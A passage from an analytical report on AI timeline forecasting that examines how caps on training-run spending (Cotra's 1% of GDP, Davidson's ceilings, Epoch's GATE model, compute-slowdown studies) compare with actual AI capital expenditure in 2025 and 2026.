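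Cottier expected growth to slow, and he also adjusted for biases in his cost estimates. He gave one forecast as his independent impression and another, with slower growth, as his "all-things-considered" view, a term forecasters use for a judgement that also gives weight to other people's opinions. The last two columns of the table apply thresholds ten times lower and ten times higher to his results.

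| Starting cost | Orders of magnitude a year | Year a run costs $233bn (90% interval) | Year at 0.1% of GDP | Year at 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.27m in mid-2022 | 0.49 | 2032 (2031–2036) | 2030 | 2034 |
| $3.27m in mid-2022 | 0.2 | 2047 (2035–2071) | 2042 | 2052 |
| $200m in 2025 (independent impression) | 0.3 | 2036 (2032–2065) | 2033 | 2039 |
| $380m in 2025 (best guess) | 0.2 | 2040 (2033–2062) | 2035 | 2045 |

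A tenfold change in the threshold moves the date by two years at the faster growth rate and by five years at the slower one. Uncertainty about the growth rate moves it more. If the largest run costs $380 million in 2025, Cottier's formula gives 2034 at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and 2053 at 0.1, and both rates are within his range. He holds the threshold at $233 billion, but letting it grow by 3% a year with the economy would make his best guess only a little over a year later.

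Cottier's dates are for reaching a level of spending, not for transformative AI. A higher cap makes them later because spending takes longer to reach it, whereas in Cotra's model a higher cap brings transformative AI forward or leaves its date unchanged.

Cottier's best guess closely matches Cotra's spending path, which passes $233 billion late in 2040. He starts from $380 million instead of her $1 billion, but his projected spending doubles every 18 months instead of every two years, and the differences cancel out. The match only weakly confirms her forecast, because his data alone gave 2032 or 2047, depending on which systems he included, and he described his adjustments as partly intuitive.

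### What newer cost estimates show

Later data support the earlier dates. GPT-4 came out nine months after Minerva, and Cottier and colleagues later estimated its cost at $40 million, about 12 times Minerva's. Part of that gap may come from the change in method, since Cottier had warned that his estimates could be several times too low or too high.

Such errors move his dates only slightly. If Minerva cost three times as much as he calculated, a run would reach the threshold about one year sooner at the faster growth rate and about two and a half years sooner at the slower one.

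The newer growth rate, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which falls between Cottier's two trends. If costs grew at that rate from GPT-4 onwards, a training run would cost $233 billion in 2033. That is a year later than his simple extrapolation and the first year of the 90% interval around his best guess. At this rate, a tenfold change in the cap would move the date by 2.6 years.

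### Davidson's two ceilings

Davidson capped both the world's total spending on compute and the fraction of that compute that one training run can use. In his full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), worldwide spending can rise to 10% of gross world product a year. Wages make up about 60% of GDP, and he argued that if AI systems did the work that human brains do now, the world might spend a similar share of GDP on renting the chips they run on. He reduced this to 10% because AI systems have other running costs and because AI labour might earn less than human labour, for instance if a shortage of physical inputs held back production.

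The largest run can use at most 10% of the computation that the world's chips could perform in a year. For example, it could occupy 30% of the chips for four months. Davidson thought this somewhat aggressive but expected developers to have strong economic reasons to combine their chips for large runs. Together the ceilings give:

**largest run ≤ 10% of GWP × 10% = 1% of GWP**

He valued GWP at $85 trillion, using market exchange rates, so 1% was $850 billion. This is about four times Cotra's cap, which he converted to 0.25% of GWP. He justified the higher limit by arguing that AI systems would already be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time someone trained AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can readily do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

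The result is again 1% by coincidence. Elsewhere in the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson caps worldwide spending at 30% of GWP and calculates that the largest run could cost 3%. Both versions use the same argument about wages, which starts from an observed figure for the economy, 60%, and reduces it to 30% or 10% by a guess.

The 1% also covers only the use of the chips during the run. To estimate global compute, Davidson assumed that the world's stock of chips equals two years of production. If the world spent 10% of GWP on chips each year, 30% of that stock would have cost 6% of a year's GWP, or about $5 trillion at his starting GWP. Several owners would presumably have to pool their chips.

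The argument about wages works best when AI already does much of the world's cognitive work. Davidson's Open Philanthropy summary estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP, or roughly 10% of it. Buyers who spent 10% of world GDP on compute would then be spending everything that AI added. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his post about the same research, equates 6% of tasks with about $3 trillion a year. At that level, a 10% ceiling would allow spending of about three times what AI could add. Investors may spend ahead of revenue for a while, but they would need to be very confident of later profits.

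### How spending accelerates after investors "wake up"

Davidson argued that AI less capable than AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI was only tens of billions. He therefore expected spending to accelerate once companies and governments "wake up" to this potential. According to his Open Philanthropy summary, the model assumes that they wake up when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, though a footnote gives 3%. "Readily" means that organisations would find automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year.

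From then on, Davidson expected chip production, rather than willingness to pay, to limit the world's supply of compute. To estimate how fast production could grow, he looked at industries that had expanded quickly, including munitions factories in the Second World War. Carey and Cotra had also looked at wartime, but they used spending as evidence of how much a country would pay.

| Comparison | Growth rate per year | Davidson's reservation |
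|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% | Demand would be much higher after the wake-up |
| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | 14–29% | TSMC can hire experts from its rivals |
| Wartime munitions production | 20–45% | Chips have a much more complex supply chain |
| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% | The assumption about doubling seems aggressive |

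He settled on 22% based on the last three rows and said he would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. These rates are continuously compounded, so at 22% spending grows about 1.25-fold a year and doubles roughly every three years.

The cost of the largest run can grow faster than this until the run's share of the world's chips reaches its limit. Lohn, the CSET researcher, estimated global computing capacity for Davidson, and a tenth of a year's output came to between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest publicly known run in July 2022 had used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude.

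Davidson expected this room to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030. He thought the cost of the largest run would rise about 400-fold by then, from $10 million to $4 billion, while the amount of computing hardware grew only about fivefold. After the wake-up, his growth rates add up as follows:

**growth in spending on the largest run = 22% (worldwide spending) + 75% (the run's share of it) = 97%**

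This is about 2.6-fold growth a year. Once the run's share reaches its limit, only the 22% growth remains. Davidson is inconsistent about how fast the share grows. A rate of 75% means it roughly doubles each year, but he also writes that it triples.

Davidson's $4 billion forecast for 2030 now looks low. If costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured, the largest training run would cost about $14 billion by the start of that year. Spending may therefore be approaching the cap earlier than he expected, which would leave less room for rapid growth after the wake-up.

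Davidson also left out the effect of demand on chip prices and treated spending on compute as a measure of the number of chips. If buyers competed for a limited supply, prices would rise and spending could approach 1% of GWP with much less compute than the model assumes.

### How much his dates depend on the ceiling

In Davidson's simulations, AGI usually arrives before spending on the largest run reaches 1% of GWP. In a rough calculation with his growth rates, if investors wake up in 2030, when the largest run costs $4 billion and its share of the world's compute can still grow tenfold, the run would cost about $80 billion by 2033. Its cost would then grow by a quarter each year and reach 1% of GWP in about 2048, four years after his best-guess date for AGI. Faster economic growth from AI wouldn't make the run reach 1% sooner, because in his model it raises spending and GWP at the same rate.

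Cotra's lower cap would have a small effect in this example. Spending would reach 0.25% of GWP in 2040. If it then grew only as fast as the economy, the largest run in 2044 would be half as large as it would be without the cap. Better chips and algorithms would make up the difference in a little over a year, or sooner if AI was already speeding up research.

Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy compares his dates with Cotra's at different compute requirements.

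| FLOP needed for AGI with 2020 algorithms | Date in Cotra's model | Date in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, which Davidson assumes takes a tenth as much effective compute as AGI, so his model gives earlier dates than hers for a harder target. He attributes about six years of the shift to AI systems that speed up research and economic growth before AGI, and only about two years to faster growth in the share of world GDP spent on the largest training run. Other parts of his model make the dates later.

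He also tested how each input affects the length of the takeoff, which is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The compute needed for AGI mattered most. A spending ceiling is not among the seven inputs he lists as most important. Epoch AI, which programmed the model, calls this sensitivity analysis superficial in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

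In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer also criticized Davidson for changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their default values, which can mislead if the effect of one input depends on another. The reviewer asked for tests that average over many values of the other inputs and for tests that change two inputs together. The effect of the spending ceiling probably depends on how much compute AGI requires. In the example above, if AGI requires 10^36 FLOP, it arrives in 2044, before spending reaches the ceiling, so raising the ceiling changes nothing. If it requires 10^39 FLOP, it arrives in 2050, two years after spending reaches the ceiling, so a higher ceiling could bring the date forward.

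### Spending that a cap on training leaves out

Money can also affect the date of AGI by funding research on better chips. In Cotra's model, chips improve at a fixed rate until they reach a limit, regardless of how much is spent on developing them. In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, each doubling of cumulative investment in chip research leads to about five doublings in FLOP per dollar.

Davidson argued that a buyer planning a $1 trillion training run should be willing to pay $500 billion for research that doubles FLOP per dollar. The same amount of compute would then cost $500 billion, so the total bill would be unchanged, and later runs would be cheaper too. The semiconductor industry was spending only about $70 billion a year on research, so a training budget near the cap could attract far more money to chip research. Davidson expected the faster growth in research spending to take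 more than ten years to have its full effect on chips.

He set a separate ceiling for this research, at 3% of GWP in the full report and 1% in the Open Philanthropy summary. To reach the 3%, about $2.5 trillion a year, he applied the industry's existing ratio of research to revenue to the $30 trillion in revenue that he thought chip makers might eventually earn. That gave about $5 trillion, which he halved because the whole world was spending only about $2 trillion a year on research of every kind.

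A developer can also spend more on running a model after training. An AI system may perform better if it generates many answers and selects the best one. Davidson gives the example of a training run ten times smaller than AGI would otherwise require, offset by a hundred times as much computation for each task. In his model, this kind of substitution brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. A cap on the cost of one training run doesn't limit the extra computation, because it takes place after the run.

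The reviewer noted that the model left this option out by default and thought Davidson should include it because the results were so sensitive to it. Unlike a higher cap, a lower compute requirement for training also helps when spending is below the cap.

### The share of the world's chips and the length of takeoff

The limit on the share of the world's compute used for one training run affects the length of the takeoff more directly than the limit on worldwide spending does. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as training AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks. In his simplified calculation, developers gain one order of magnitude by using ten times as large a fraction of the world's chips for one run. They gain the other three from more chips, better hardware and better algorithms, at 0.4 orders of magnitude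 a year, which takes about eight years.

If the fraction had already reached its limit when the takeoff began, those other sources of growth would have to cover all four orders of magnitude, and the takeoff would last ten years. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, a tenfold increase in the fraction would cut the takeoff from five years to two and a half. These figures leave out the speed-up from AI that automates research. Davidson's full model includes it and gives a median takeoff of about three years.

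Using a larger fraction of the chips is also central to Davidson's scenarios in which the takeoff lasts less than a year. He imagined one large company or government buying most of a year's output from TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and using it for a run 100 times larger than any before. Developers who scale up their runs earlier leave less room for such a jump, so higher spending today could make the later takeoff slower. But Davidson warned that higher spending might also bring the wake-up forward and leave less time for safety work.

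### How much of this is new evidence about the cap

Cottier's study and Davidson's model provide little independent support for Cotra's 1%. Cottier used her figure as a threshold, so his dates depend on it and can't confirm it. His new evidence was about the cost of past runs and how fast it was growing. Davidson offered a new argument, but his 1% applies to GWP and comes from multiplying two rough ceilings. If he had kept the 30% ceiling on worldwide spending, his limit would have been 12 times Cotra's.

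Epoch AI's Direct Approach combines its own estimate of the compute requirement with a limit on the share of GWP that can be spent on one training run. Whether its dates match Cotra's therefore doesn't show whether her cap was right.

Cottier recommended research on investment in AI, how developers divide their spending and how much revenue their systems earn, to improve estimates of their willingness to spend. Davidson's model had no theory of investment decisions. In the Open Philanthropy summary, he listed this as a limitation and called his assumptions about investment before and after the wake-up "hacky" because they didn't represent anyone's incentives to invest.

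## Since 2024: models that replace the fixed cap

Cotra and Davidson had to assume a limit on spending. Newer models estimate one from the benefits AI could bring, the supply of chips and electricity, or the financial accounts of AI companies.

### Spending chosen for its returns

Epoch AI's GATE model has no spending cap. An imaginary "social planner" runs the world economy on behalf of a typical household and divides each year's output between consumption and several kinds of investment:

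**consumption + compute hardware + chip research + software research + other capital ≤ world output**

The planner chooses the division that gives the household the greatest welfare over all future years. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's technical paper on the model, defines welfare as:

**welfare = ∫ u(c(t)) × e^(−(β − g)t) dt**

Here c(t) is consumption per person in year t, u is the benefit a person gets from it, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and g is population growth.

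Investment in compute pays off by automating work. Once effective training compute passes a threshold, each further tenfold increase lets AI perform the same additional share of all labour tasks, until it can perform them all. The planner uses the rest of the compute to run the trained models as "digital workers", and shifts output from consumption to investment until an extra dollar would benefit the household as much if consumed now as if invested for later.

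Bringing full automation forward can justify enormous investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025) point out in *AI and explosive growth redux* that worldwide pay for labour is about $50 trillion a year, and that much of it would go to AI under full automation. Suppose full automation is 20 years away and extra investment today would bring it forward by one year. If the gain is $50 trillion in 20 years, it is worth about $19 trillion today at a discount rate of 5% a year, or $7 trillion at 10%.

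Under GATE's default settings, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product. That total covers research and all hardware, but even if the largest training run accounted for only a tenth of it, that run would cost $2.5 trillion, or eight times 1% of US GDP.

Several frictions already hold spending down in this default version. The cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. Hardware loses 30% of its value each year. Waste heat also limits total usable compute, though only at levels far beyond today's.

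Users can switch on three more frictions. The first lowers the planner's expected return on research, because a company that pays for research shares the benefits with its competitors. Potlogea and Ho cut this return by a factor of ten and found that investment in 2025 barely changed. The second is uncertainty about how much AI can automate. When they added a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, the two frictions together reduced investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%. The third prevents workers from changing jobs when AI automates their tasks, which makes the remaining human work a tighter bottleneck.

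The first friction probably has so little effect because it applies only to research on chips and software. The planner still counts the full benefit of the chips themselves. This is reasonable for chips that run finished models, since their owner can charge for their use, but less reasonable for training, because competitors can train similar models and drive down the price.

GATE therefore carries out only the first step of the calculation that Cotra suggested in 2020. It estimates how much value advanced AI would create for the world, but it doesn't model individual firms, so it can't show how much of that value one firm would keep or how much money that firm could raise. In a review of the model, the economist Ben Golub notes that the paper doesn't present the planner's choice as a stand-in for what a market would do.

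The missing steps can reduce the spending that is justified by a factor of a hundred, even with the same view of what AI can do. In the example above, bringing automation forward by a year was worth $19 trillion to the planner. A firm that expected to keep a tenth of this and had a one-in-ten chance of success could justify spending $190 billion on the whole project, or 0.6% of US GDP.

Potlogea and Ho don't know why actual investment is so far below GATE's figure. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or special taxes, may be unsure what it costs to automate physical work, or may be following one another. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. For example, Epoch AI warns that in GATE, AI software can replace human labour in every task, when in practice many tasks would also need robots.

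The GATE paper nevertheless presents its results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That is a claim about how much should be spent, rather than a forecast. For forecasting, GATE suggests that a lack of potential benefits is unlikely to be what limits spending.

### What an Apollo-sized budget could buy

Berg and Ho's analysis of an AI "Manhattan Project" starts from a budget and works out the largest training run it could pay for. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, the budget would be $122 billion a year. At NASA's peak share during Apollo, it would be $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the larger figure for each of three years, up to the end of 2027:

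**$244bn × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP**

Hardware takes 80% of the money, and each year's chips deliver 1.3 times as much compute per dollar as the previous year's. The project runs all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. A less precise number format doubles that speed, which accounts for the final factor of two. At the Manhattan Project's share, the result would be half as large.

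Berg and Ho check their first calculation against Nvidia's sales. They estimate that AI hardware in the United States was worth $99 billion in mid-2025 and that buyers would add about $230 billion a year on average. A project that pooled nearly all of it would have computing power equal to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which they say could perform 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With the speed and number format from the first calculation, the same chips would manage about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, closer to their headline result of 2 × 10^29, which would be 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

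The two budgets are similar because NASA's peak share of GDP is about what US buyers would spend on AI chips anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing. Most of the project's advantage therefore comes from pooling the chips in one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about a year of normal growth. The full project would reach this scale about two years ahead of the existing trend.

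Berg and Ho also examine whether the project could get enough electricity at one site. They calculate that it would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. They conclude that chips would run short before power did.

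The 7.4 GW is probably too low because the power calculation includes the 40% utilisation rate, and a chip that performs 40% of its possible operations still draws most of its full power. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects that AI data centres will need 62 GW for the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. At that rate, 27 million would need almost 17 GW. The planned gas plants couldn't supply that, so the project would have to take power from other users or split the run between sites.

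Other problems could slow the project. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start it but would cut off most of the chips. Developers need time for test runs before each large increase in scale, and extra demand would raise chip prices.

Even a project of this size would stay far below a 1% cap on the cost of one run. It would spend $732 billion over three years, or 2.4% of one year's US GDP. Its chips would be worth only about $460 billion by the start of the run, because the older ones would have lost value. Using them for 100 days would cost about $40 billion, or roughly 0.1% of GDP, by Cottier and colleagues' formula. The government would have to spend 6% to 7% of GDP every year to reach the cap in three years.

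### What one company can finance

Dean forecasts the finances of a leading AI company, starting from OpenAI's accounts. The table shows his figures in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4 | 14 | 45 | 140 |
| Cost of compute | 6 | 16 | 40 | 100 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 150% | 114% | 89% | 71% |

Investors cover the gap between revenue and the cost of compute in the first two years. From 2026 revenue exceeds that cost, so spending can keep growing only if customers keep paying more. Dean cites a forecast by the research firm FutureSearch in which such a company goes from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue in about four years, faster than any company before it.

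In 2027 the company uses between 20% and 30% of its compute for training. That comes to roughly $25 billion for the year, less than a tenth of 1% of US GDP. In AI 2027, superintelligent AI arrives by the end of that year, so a 1% cap doesn't affect its dates. Dean stresses that his figures for how the company uses its compute depend on the scenario's rapid progress, while his forecasts of chip supply mostly don't.

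He expects the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with chips improving 1.35-fold a year and production growing 1.65-fold. The supply of fast memory and the capacity to package it with chips limit production growth. He expects the leading company's compute to grow faster, by 3.4-fold a year, because its share of the total also rises.

Dean expects a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, after 2027. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023, so manufacturers could make more of them by taking capacity from other products. By 2027 AI chips could be using about 40% of that production. From then on, Dean expects growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25-fold a year, whatever buyers are willing to pay.

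*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, argues that money will run out at about the same time. A training system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and its successor at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If costs kept growing at that rate, 2.35-fold a year, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post calls the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure implausible unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then.

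By a rough calculation, a $140 billion system costs about $53 billion a year and a $770 billion system about $290 billion, if the hardware loses 30% of its value a year, as in GATE, and lenders and investors want an 8% return. A company that spent 71% of its revenue on compute, like Dean's in 2027, would need yearly revenue of about $75 billion for the first system and $410 billion for the second.

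These prices are for whole systems. A training run of three and a half months would use up about 9% of the price, or $13 billion for the 2028 system and $72 billion for the 2030 one. If funding runs out somewhere between the two systems, the most expensive run would cost between about 0.04% and 0.2% of US GDP. By purchase price, the limit is between 0.4% and 2%. That range includes Cotra's 1% only because it measures the price of a whole system rather than the cost of a training run.

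Investors may also hesitate long before they run out of money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between a project's start and the finished product. Investors who want to see the returns from one system before they pay for the next therefore wait longer each time. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, there would be a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

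Epoch AI hasn't always forecast such a slowdown. Its *AI 2030* argues that investment, compute and power can all keep growing at current rates until 2030, but names a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons growth might depart from that trend.

### How slower compute growth delays a date

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect AI progress. It measures progress by the research organisation METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

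In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If compute grows more slowly, training runs grow more slowly and so does algorithmic progress. Because both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at steady rates, the model implies a simple relationship:

**growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute**

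Here research compute includes both training and experiments. If its growth rate halves, so does that of the time horizon.

To test part of this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons almost three times as long. The relationship was similar in both families, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. The evidence is limited because it comes from two families and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores.

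They projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information published in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The delays are relative to a forecast in which the past trend continues.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
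| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Longer tasks and higher reliability bring longer delays because AI reaches these milestones later, so more of the remaining progress takes place after the slowdown. If growth slows abruptly, the delay is:

**delay = (date on the old trend − date of the slowdown) × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)**

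If growth falls to a third of its old rate, for example, a milestone due one year after the slowdown comes two years late, and one due four years after it comes eight years late.

The delays would be shorter if the horizon grew faster than the seven-month trend, because AI would reach more milestones before the slowdown. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

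The model also assumes that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers and let their number keep growing, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The assumption matters more if AI systems do the research. The model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. If that happened, the delays could disappear.

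In Davidson's model, automation can make up for some of the lost compute. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), research progress in Davidson's model depends on compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and the share of research tasks that AI can do. Slower compute growth reduces the first two, but the third can keep rising as AI improves.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also seems to have lowered its expectations for compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* starts from Dean's figures but assumes somewhat slower growth, in line with what it describes as the project's forthcoming work. The forecast projects that growth in AI compute will fall from 3.4-fold a year historically and 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

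### How this changes the effect of a cap

A spending cap also causes a slowdown, so the same formula applies. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, the formula reproduces the earlier result that a 1% cap delays the forecast date by 3.2 years, from late 2048 to 2052.

Cotra assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate even when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress slows in proportion. Under their assumption, effective compute would grow by only 0.69 doublings a year, instead of 0.94, once spending reached the cap. The cap would then delay the 2048 date by nearly seven years, and cutting a binding cap from 1% to 0.1% would add about seven and a half years instead of three and a half. The finding that Cotra's dates are not very sensitive to the cap therefore depends partly on her assumption that better algorithms don't require more compute.

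The next table applies the formula to several slowdowns. Except in the first row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute.

| Cause of the slowdown | Start | New growth rate as a share of the old | Delay if due 3 years after the start | Delay if due 6 years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 1% cap, with steady algorithmic progress | 2042 | 67% | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| Cotra's 1% cap, with slower algorithmic progress | 2042 | 49% | 3 years | 6 years |
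| Dean's wafer shortage, if the leading company's share stops rising | 2028 | 43% | 4 years | 8 years |
| Funding limit in *Slowdown After 2028* | after 2028 | 27% | 8 years | 17 years |

The last row is the most severe because it assumes that the budget for a training system stops growing. Compute then grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, at 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase that the post forecasts between 2022 and 2028 would take until about 2050. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, another forecaster expected chip production to keep growing and put the rate after 2028 at 1.56-fold a year. That would raise the share in the table from 27% to 35% and cut the delay for six years' worth of growth from 17 years to 11.

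Algorithmic progress may also take time to slow. Another commenter guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because companies would learn to use what they had more efficiently. The effect of a compute slowdown by 2029 might then not be obvious until 2031 or 2032.

The start of a slowdown depends on the percentage cap, the cost of current runs and how fast that cost grows. In Cotra's model, spending doubles every two years, so a tenfold higher cap postpones the slowdown by about seven years. If spending grows 2.35-fold a year, the same change postpones it by less than three years.

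A forecast that uses 1% of GDP as the limit could therefore start the slowdown too late. If the 2028 system costs $140 billion and a training run on it uses up $13 billion, a run would reach 1% of US GDP in about 2032 at the same growth rate. But the money might run out in 2029, or the wafers in 2028. If the slowdown is as sharp as the one in the last row of the table, each year that a forecast is late in starting it puts later milestones almost three years too early.

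## 2025 and 2026: actual spending set against the cap

How soon a spending cap starts to limit developers depends on how much they spend now. The industry's spending on AI hardware in 2026 is about 2,000 times the cost of the best-documented recent training run. The table shows several amounts as shares of 2026 GDP, using the IMF's October 2026 forecasts of $32.64 trillion for the United States and about $128 trillion for the world at market exchange rates.

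| Spending | $bn | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run for Grok 4 (2025) | 0.49 | 0.0015% | 0.0004% |
| Three-month run on all of the largest data centre | about 3.8 | 0.012% | 0.003% |
| Purchase price of the largest data centre | about 47 | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 | 50 | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| Amazon's capex in 2026 | 220 | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| Capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 | about 730 | 2.2% | 0.57% |
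| All AI capex in 2026, at a yearly rate | nearly 1,000 | 3% | 0.8% |

### The cost of one run

Elon Musk's company xAI released the language model Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. Epoch AI based the estimate on known details about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI scaled up from there.

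The estimate works out at about $2 per chip-hour. By Cottier and colleagues' formula, an H100 that cost $40,000 to $50,000, including its share of the system, loses $1.50 to $1.80 of its value per hour, excluding electricity. The $490 million is therefore a reasonable measure of amortised cost, which is the closest kind of cost to Cotra's spending term.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether a run in 2026 cost much more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. But the database has cost estimates for only some models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, so a billion-dollar run could have taken place without appearing in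 the chart.

A company's compute budget sets an upper limit on what it can spend on a single training run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if one run used all of that money, it would cost 0.15% of US GDP, less than a sixth of Cotra's cap.

### The price of the largest cluster

The largest AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. In its newest ranking, Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing hardware draws 1,246 megawatts (MW) and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. In a week, the site could supply all the chip-hours used to train Grok 4.

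Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a cost of $35.8 billion for August 2026, when the site had 946 MW, and projects $58.0 billion for 1,531 MW in early 2027. Both figures come to about $38 million per megawatt, so the present site would have cost about $47 billion. The second-largest site by power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon-designed chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts its cost at $39.3 billion. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a fixed price per megawatt, that margin puts the cost of the present Colossus 2 site between $34 billion and $66 billion.

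A three-month training run on all of Colossus 2 would use up about 8% of the purchase price, or $3.8 billion, which is only about 1/87 of the cap. SpaceXAI would have to free up the computers for the run, because Anthropic and Cursor, a programming software company, also use the site.

The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, the price of the record site has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. If it kept rising at that rate from $47 billion, it would pass 1% of US GDP in early 2029.

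The sites under construction are smaller than this trend implies. The trend would put the most expensive site at about $185 billion in mid-2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW, which would cost $86 billion at Colossus 2's cost per megawatt. Epoch AI's older *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast more than $100 billion for Fairwater.

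SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times. That would be about 0.8% of US GDP. It is also nearly five times what Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have cost by early 2027, so most of the money would have to pay for expansion beyond that projection. Because the plan is so large and the report is second-hand, it is weak evidence of what SpaceX will spend.

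### The industry has passed 1% of US GDP

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $224 billion on capex in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Their spending passed 1% of US GDP in 2025, reaching 1.3%. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts for 2026, which totaled at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

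The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion, or about 3.4% of US GDP, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Epoch AI's count of all companies' spending on AI chips and data centres approaches a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which is still below 1% of gross world product.

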